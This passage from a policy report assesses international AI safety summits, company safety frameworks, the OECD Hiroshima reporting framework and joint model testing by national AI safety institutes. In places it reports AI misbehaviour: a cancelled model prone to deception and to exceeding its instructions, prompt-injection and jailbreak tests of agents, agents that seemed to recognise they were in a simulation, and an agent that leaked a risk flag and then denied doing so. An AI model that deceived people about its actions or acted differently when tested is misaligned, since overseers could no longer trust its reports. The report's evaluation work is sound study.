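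The wording weakened again at the 2025 Paris summit, as the number of signatories more than doubled. But the French hosts had widened the agenda beyond safety, so the text might have been similar with only twenty signatories. There is some evidence that declarations with more signatories tend to have weaker wording, but too little to treat this as a rule.

### Scoring whether governments comply

The best-known method for checking summit promises comes from the G7 Research Group, a team of scholars and students at the University of Toronto. After each G7 summit, the group selects some of the commitments, defines what counts as keeping each one, and looks for evidence of what members did before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite.

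The same scale could be applied to the whistleblower promise in the 2026 Paris Declaration. Suppose a government gets +1 if it opens a confidential channel that covers AI companies' staff, 0 if it publishes a draft law or begins a consultation, and −1 if it does neither. Suppose also that after a year four of the nine governments have opened a channel, three have published drafts and two have done nothing. These results are invented for illustration. The average is

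(4 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) / 9 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22.

The Research Group converts this average to a percentage by adding one and halving the result, which gives about 61 per cent. Only four of the nine governments complied, so the figure is not the share of governments that did. The average would also be 2/9 if two governments had open channels and seven had drafts, but that group would have half as many channels and no government that had ignored its promise. Readers therefore need the individual scores as well as the average.

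Checking whether governments complied with their commitments is much better than counting signatures because it shows what they did after signing. The results still depend on which commitments researchers choose to assess and where they draw the line between partial and full compliance. Much of the evidence comes from government documents, and governments publicise what they have done more readily than what they have dropped.

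A more basic problem is that easy promises get high scores. A government that promised to "recognize the value" of incident reporting could score +1 by giving a speech, while one that promised a reporting law and got it halfway through parliament would score 0. Downs and colleagues described the same problem using a school orchestra that makes fewer mistakes because it plays easier music. A high compliance score for an AI commitment is therefore informative only when read alongside the commitment itself.

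The scores don't establish causes either. Counting only action taken after the summit excludes old policies, but still credits the declaration for new ones that were already planned. This could easily happen with the whistleblower promise. The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, a year before the 2026 Paris Declaration. Finland, France and the Netherlands could cite that channel as evidence that their citizens have somewhere to report breaches, even though the declaration didn't bring it about.

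### Three promises traced

The Seoul promise on thresholds is the fairest test of whether a summit deadline works, because it had a date, a subject and named participants. No shared thresholds appeared in Paris in February 2025. Twenty-one months later, Stanciuc observed that the 2026 Paris Declaration still had no shared risk limits, and reported that the French safety organisation CeSIA thought the text was too weak. Individual companies did write their own thresholds, following separate pledges they made in Seoul. The next summit's text did not explain why the governments had missed their deadline.

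The AI safety institutes are the summit organisers' best evidence that declarations lead to action, because they have staff and budgets and they test models. Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one the same week. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that they intended such institutes to work together. The institutes' international network first met in November 2024, the same month that Canada and South Korea opened theirs.

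Some of this would have happened without any summit. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, more than six months before Bletchley. The American announcement followed an executive order on AI that officials had been preparing for months. There is a stronger case that the summits influenced the countries that came later, and the Network itself, which needed several governments to agree at the same time. But the rapid spread of chatbots after 2022 also gave every government a reason to hire people who understood AI. The summits seem to deserve credit for the Network and for the timing of some later institutes, but much less for Britain's.

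The third promise is still pending. On 30 November 2026, three weeks after the 2026 Paris Declaration, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain's institute, AISI, will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Because the promise names a body and a deadline, anyone will be able to check whether AISI keeps it.

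The proposal has four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The technology should serve good purposes such as medicine. The first three closely resemble commitments in the 2026 Paris Declaration, which Britain had signed, but the resemblance alone does not show that the declaration led to the proposal.

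But the British announcement doesn't mention the declaration, and it gives several other reasons for acting. One is a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, whose speed and nature suggested to the prime minister that the attackers had used AI tools. Another is a letter from AISI, which Burnham read to a committee of MPs. It warns that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, adds that a parliamentary report from a fortnight earlier had set out many of the same principles. The dates support his account, though he has an interest in it because he describes the report as "our" work.

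The new funding and legislation are no easier to attribute to the 2026 Paris Declaration. Britain's Budget added £500 million for AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so the amount for testing alone is unclear. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would fine those that don't comply. These requirements are far more specific than anything on incidents in the declaration. But the bill covers cyberattacks rather than AI systems that escape control, and the government introduced it in November 2025, a year before the declaration.

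### Deadlines and delay

Summit organisers argue that a fixed date forces decisions. Ministers want something to announce, so officials find money and settle disputes that might otherwise drag on for years. The institutes launched around Bletchley and Seoul fit this account, as does Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that began at the 2025 Paris summit with an initial $400 million from governments, philanthropies and companies. However, Current AI's purpose is to widen access to AI rather than to restrain developers.

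Critics say the declarations require little of anyone. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, concludes that summits and partnerships such as GPAI support discussion without leading to binding agreements, and mostly give governments a place to share concerns. That is a fair description of the declarations, but binding force is a demanding test, and a testing institute can be useful without it. Most of what the summits can claim to have achieved lies in the institutions that governments announced alongside them, and a country's signature on the main declaration doesn't show whether it created one.

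A future deadline can also give a government a reason to wait. The G20 summit that is supposed to agree the Manchester Compact takes place in November 2027. When MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI law, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, and it has no timetable for a law.

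This order is defensible, because a developer that works in many countries is more likely to follow one set of rules than twenty, and Britain acting alone might only lead companies to release their models elsewhere first. Burnham also accepted that governments may need to start on safeguards before the summit. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so the Compact will need the agreement of governments that did not sign in Paris. If they agree only to something like the New Delhi text, Britain will have waited a year for a weaker version of principles it had already endorsed.

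## Company safety pledges and reports made through forums

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would set out how the company will manage the most severe risks from its models. Twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed the pledge had published a framework by March 2025. Governments at Seoul set themselves the same deadline to propose shared risk thresholds, and they missed it.

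### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI and Minimax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

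The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments. The first four cover decisions about a model:

1. The company will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
3. It will explain how it chooses and applies safeguards that keep risks below those thresholds.
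4. It will set out what it does when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies also promised to keep improving their methods, to give named people responsibility and resources, to be open about how they carry out the pledge, and to explain whether governments or other outsiders take part in their assessments.

The promise to stop is firmer than anything in the government declarations. But the pledge requires each company to set its own thresholds, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the pledge. A company may also withhold commercially sensitive information, and may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

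The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, then it will not release the model until it has safeguards that block such requests and security that protects the model from theft.

### Who met the deadline

Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). They were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had signed in Seoul, and Magic, which had not. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows the other signatories' progress a month after the deadline.

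| Position in March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (in draft) |
| Something narrower published (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

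*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, evidently because it includes IBM and Samsung.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Since all twelve were on METR's list by March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of the year, around the time of the summit. Some of these companies might have written a framework eventually, but without the deadline it is hard to explain why so many did so at once.

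Progress then stopped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same twelve companies with a framework and the same six without. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, covers only nine companies, including two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai. Neither had a published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

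### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues did their audit at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

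Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Amazon and Microsoft each scored 18, Nvidia and xAI each 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

The totals are low partly because of the benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. But that is three times the median of 18 per cent, so most companies could improve substantially by adopting practices their competitors already follow.

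The specific gaps matter more than the total scores. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has yet listed. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks leave major decisions, such as whether to pause development, to the company's discretion without making clear who decides. If such a company released a dangerous model, an outsider might be unable to show that it had broken a promise.

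Auditing the wording of a safety pledge can show whether a threshold is precise, but not whether it is set at the right level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta's framework had unusually concrete thresholds but required safeguards only at too high a level.

### Publishing a framework and following it

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations. According to TIME, Google published a card with a brief safety section 22 days later and detailed test results on 28 April. By then it had offered the model to all its free users. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge.

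PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, argued that Google's late publication broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment. This charge is the weaker of its two, because the promise covers when a company tests a model, not when it publishes the results, and Google had said that it tested the model before release. PauseAI also argued that Google broke the promise to explain the role of outsiders, because it would not say whether governments had tested the model even when reporters asked. This charge is much stronger, since Google's updated card mentioned external testers without naming any.

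Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that Britain's AISI and other outside testers had checked the model. It also told TIME that AISI received the model only after its release. The public learned about the government's role from that statement, five months late.

Google had called the March version "experimental", and the Seoul text does not define deployment. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The pledge also applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI's reason was defensible, but the signatories had not appointed anyone to decide whether it was right.

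xAI's conduct is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. The final version, which came out the month after Grok 4, no longer included them. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a threshold can't restrain a company that can delete it.

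Safety frameworks have also changed how companies release models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy requires stronger protection against weapons misuse, so it applied that protection. The if-then commitment worked as intended, but Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so little of this can be credited to the summit.

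OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. The Seoul pledge was supposed to produce this kind of result, a company giving up a product it had planned to sell, but neither account links the decision to that pledge or to a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

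### The retreat from promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It specifically criticises the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy for weakening the commitment to pause. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of that policy since February 2026, though a revision does not necessarily weaken a policy.

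As the race game would predict, a promise to stop regardless of competitors is hard to keep, while a promise to stop if others do is more believable but has no effect until someone arranges for the others to stop. The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, but it lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation.

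By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals do not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Only governments could settle those questions for every developer, and they have not yet done so at the summits.

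### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, asks companies to describe their practices rather than set limits. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 voluntary actions. These include testing models before and after release, reporting on what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting systems against theft and finding ways to label AI-generated content. Others include safety research, protecting personal data and using AI to address problems such as climate change.

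The code names specific dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. But its only guidance on what to do when a test finds one of these dangers is "appropriate mitigation", so a company could follow all 11 actions without deciding what would make it stop.

The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor how organisations apply the code. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The sections covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it publishes, who is responsible for risk, how it labels AI content, what safety research it supports, and how it tries to benefit society.

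When the OECD framework opened, thirteen companies had promised to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All thirteen did, although Amazon's report came out six months after the April deadline. Later submissions brought the first round to 25 reports, by organizations ranging from Microsoft to a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, Mistral and xAI did not submit reports.

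### What the reports contain and who checks them

OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations attest that their reports are accurate. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public listing if its conduct contradicts its report, but the rules don't assign anyone to look for contradictions.

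Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the first reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models, so readers often cannot compare answers. Most reports did not distinguish measures already in use from those still planned. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

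The Hiroshima reports disclose less than they could, partly because many of the questions asked whether an organisation had a certain practice, which invites a general yes. Some of the companies that build the underlying models, and so have the most to disclose, mainly linked to policies they had already published. A developer's safety framework is more informative than its Hiroshima report about whether it would delay a dangerous model.

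The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which analyses the first 20 reports, found, however, that writing them helped companies clarify responsibilities and improve communication between technical, legal and executive teams. For some organisations the report was also a "diplomatic signal of alignment with international norms", which helps their reputation rather than safety.

The same participants objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, because it might penalise honesty. Their objection is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, since a company that admitted to a weak incident plan would rank below one that exaggerated. But customers cannot reward the better companies without some way to compare them, so someone would have to check the answers before ranking the reports.

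### The second reporting round

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler, has separate questions for organisations that build models and those that only use them, and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The main aim was to attract smaller organisations.

About 55 organisations pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By late November, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the OECD list. Amazon and Mistral were among those that did not. The share may rise, since reports can arrive at any time, but it is far below the first round's thirteen out of thirteen.

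The list shows 35 reports for 2026, 40 per cent more than the 25 in the first round. Nineteen came from newcomers, including the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. The other 16 came from organisations that had reported before, so nine of the original 25 had not reported again, although the OECD asks for a report every year.

The set of frontier developers that filed reports hardly changed between rounds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in both. Google almost certainly did too, since each round has one unnamed American entry and Google is known to have filed in the first. Meta and xAI filed in neither. An index that counted reports would show strong growth in company participation, but almost all of it came from organisations that do not build the models the code was mainly written for.

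### Signatories and non-signatories

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed in Seoul and those that did not. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Yi Zeng, who leads the AGILE Index, was on the panel. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall score |
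|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The seven signatories average 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. Most of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks when they signed, so it may not reflect an effect of signing. Without those three, the signatories' average drops to 0.80. Even the remaining gap may be slightly inflated, because the Seoul signature is itself one of the 37 indicators.

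Nine companies are too few to rule out a modest effect from signing, and both non-signatories are Chinese. Comparing only Chinese companies removes the difference in nationality. The three that signed (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had not published frameworks by late 2025, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not either. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to domestic regulation.

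The pledge probably made the most difference to signatories that had no safety framework at the time of the Seoul summit but had one by March 2025. There were at least eight of these: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. They average 16 per cent in the SaferAI audit, compared with 29 per cent for the three companies that had frameworks before the summit. The summit seems to have led more companies to write frameworks, but most of the new frameworks were less thorough than the earlier ones.

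### When the pledge became law

Several laws now cover safety at frontier developers, and some refer directly to safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The Future of Life Institute also lists laws in New York and Illinois that are in force or due to take effect.

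The burst of publication in early 2025 came before the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began that August and before California passed SB 53 in September, so neither can have directly caused it. Companies knew that European rules were coming, though, and some may have been preparing for them. The laws better explain what happened later. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

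Other pressures are harder to measure. Business customers could use the Hiroshima reports to choose a supplier, but in 2026 Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that governments and large buyers consider it. Worrying behaviour by AI models may have mattered more. OpenAI had paused work on some models over similar concerns before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and in the month of the cancellation the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House accord on policing themselves.

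The strongest argument for the Seoul pledge is that it made safety frameworks normal for large developers. When California's legislators decided to require one, they could point to twelve companies in four countries that already had one. But Anthropic had published the first framework in 2023, and legislators might have taken the idea from companies even if there had been no summit.

Legal force also gives companies a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks few and vague if they can be fined for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code leaves less room for few or vague promises because it sets criteria for what a framework must contain. It may also reach companies that ignored the voluntary deadline. Mistral has signed the code, so if its models are capable enough to fall under these rules, it must give regulators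 the kind of document it promised in Seoul and had still not published two years later.

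## Joint testing, shared scientific assessment and incident warnings

Safety laws and company frameworks rely on tests to show when a model has become dangerous. If two competent testers can examine the same model and get different results, a threshold shared by several countries means little. The three joint exercises the Network has run since 2024 provide good public evidence of how often testers disagree and why.

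The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members' own staff do its work. The report on its second exercise credits 46 people and the report on its third credits 70, but the lists don't show how much time each person gave. In December 2025, members changed the Network's name and changed its mandate to concentrate on the science of measuring AI systems, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. As coordinator, Britain leads the writing of their shared guidance.

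### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They deliberately chose easy, well-known tests, because they wanted to compare procedures and did not expect to learn anything new about the model. One test consisted of school maths problems. Another asked questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

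| Institute | Maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The original gap in maths came from the software. The institutes shared their code and transcripts, and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and set different limits on its length. Fixing these differences raised Singapore's score by more than six points.

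The reading comprehension scores differed because the American institute had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. No institute had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. If these scores measured a dangerous ability and a law required extra safeguards above 80, the American result would trigger the law, but the British and Singaporean results for the same model would not.

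The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages and found that the model performed much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. The institute had given the model worked examples only in English, which may have caused part of the gap.

### Testing in ten languages

Members worked on the language problem in their second exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran the tests and another AI model graded the answers. Staff from the institutes then checked the grades in languages they knew.

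In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues reported that human reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

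The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. Most often, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. A company that relied on automated grading alone could therefore overestimate how well its safeguards work.

National law caused a different kind of disagreement, about the right answer to a shared test. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law there.

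Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed. Members had learned from the pilot and this time agreed on prompts and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster.

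### The agent tests of July 2025

The Network's largest exercise dealt with AI agents. Members published the results for a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the cybersecurity tests used software its institute had written. A yes-or-no record of participation would not show that contribution.

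Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that they could not cause real harm. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a forged identity. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Other tasks contained traps that a careful assistant would notice, such as a request to publish a set of posts, one of which included a password.

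*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger agent passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent. In the conversational part of the previous exercise, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different, but it suggests that a model that answers acceptably in conversation may still act unsafely when it has tools.

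The pass rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with competence. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools, and execution failures affected about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The smaller agent did 8 points better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers thought it was too weak in Farsi to follow the hidden instructions, and they expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

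In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two AI models graded the agents' work. On average, one disagreed with human reviewers 23 per cent of the time and the other 28 per cent. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Reviewers also noticed at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. This is a problem for any safety test, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

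Britain led the cybersecurity tests, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, normally with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce per attempt produced almost no extra successes, and the uncertainty in the results stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

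Faults in the test environment were a more serious problem. They appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one exercise the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A stronger model might have worked around these faults, but a tester who overlooked them would underestimate what the models could do.

The published report's detailed analysis shows that Model E became less successful when the testers made its output more random, while Model F barely changed. The list of key findings and the official summary mistakenly reverse the two models. A reader who used only the summary would therefore adjust the wrong model, but the report's advice to find the best settings for each model before a full test holds either way.

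### Who ran the models

The nine institutes did very different work in the July 2025 exercise:

| Work | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Leading the fraud and leakage tests and running the models | Singapore |
| Running variations of those tests | France, South Korea |
| Contributing new tasks and tools | France, Kenya |
| Translating and reviewing in their own languages | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
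| Leading the cybersecurity tests | United Kingdom |
| Running the cybersecurity tests | Australia, EU, United Kingdom |
| Analysing the cybersecurity transcripts | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, South Korea |

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise.

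A country can do more of the work in joint testing without gaining much control over it, as Kenya did. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In the third they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated graders were least reliable. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice grading errors had the least control over the scoring.

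Poverty cannot fully explain this division of labour, because Canada is rich and had a similar role. Either country may have preferred to concentrate on languages, but the records don't show whether it did. The division still matters for mutual trust, because a government that has never run the tests has to rely on someone else's results or build its own capacity before it can check them.

### Singapore and South Korea repeat the experiment

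Adan and colleagues found no published exercise by the whole Network after July 2025, but two members continued testing together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested three agents on 12 office and customer-service tasks. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and built its own test software, but both used the same grading model and criteria. The table shows how often each agent completed a task with no errors and no mishandling of sensitive data.

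| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by South Korea | South Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | South Korea's tasks, run by South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The two institutes' results were within five points of each other in five of the six comparisons, which is more encouraging than Baek and colleagues' emphasis on how hard it was to reproduce results. The exception is Agent B on Singapore's tasks, where the results were 23 points apart. Each of those two figures comes from 60 runs, so if the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

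The institutes agreed that Agent B was safe but disagreed about how often it did the job correctly. Singapore found that it met every safety criterion in 100 per cent of these runs, and South Korea found that it did so in 98.3 per cent. Both would have told a regulator that Agent B handled data most safely, but they would have differed on whether it met a rule requiring it to complete half its tasks without any error.

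The average scores also do not show how often an agent made one damaging mistake. Agents generally met at least 80 per cent of the safety criteria, yet most runs contained at least one failure. In one run, an agent reasoned that it must not tell a customer about an internal risk flag, told the customer anyway, and then said it had not.

### What members now agree on

Members published eight points of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They cover testing in general:

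- set a clear objective before testing
- report methods fully enough for others to repeat the work
- match the settings to the purpose, which may be a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each test separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

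Several of these come directly from problems in the exercises. Members left five questions open, including how much information to share when someone could learn from a test how to misuse a model. They also had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance on automated testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It addresses the problem on which the three institutes differed in the pilot. It recommends that testers always grade answers in the same way, but allows them to give different models different instructions when measuring the most each can do. It also recommends that they record every change to the instructions and compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

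The guide covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It excludes how to interpret the results, agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. A regulator would need studies of this last kind to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, one of the two dangers that ministers singled out in Seoul. Members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and plan to work on agents next.

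France and Canada have since proposed answers to two of the open questions. According to AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Canadian institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous test questions and successful ways of defeating safeguards.

### Effects on releases, rules and companies

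The first two exercises could not have delayed a model's release, because anyone could already download the models. The Network also warned that its second set of results did not indicate whether a model was fit for release. In its accounts of all three exercises, the Network claims better methods and closer cooperation but does not claim that a developer changed a product.

The Network also gave up one of its few ways to put pressure on developers by not publishing which model got which result. Vij and colleagues name the two models in the second exercise but do not say which got 85.1 per cent and which got 73.7 per cent. In the third exercise, the names were withheld altogether. Anonymity is fair while the tests are still unreliable, and it probably makes it easier to cooperate with companies. But customers cannot use anonymous results to choose the safer model, and developers have less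 reason to worry about a bad result.

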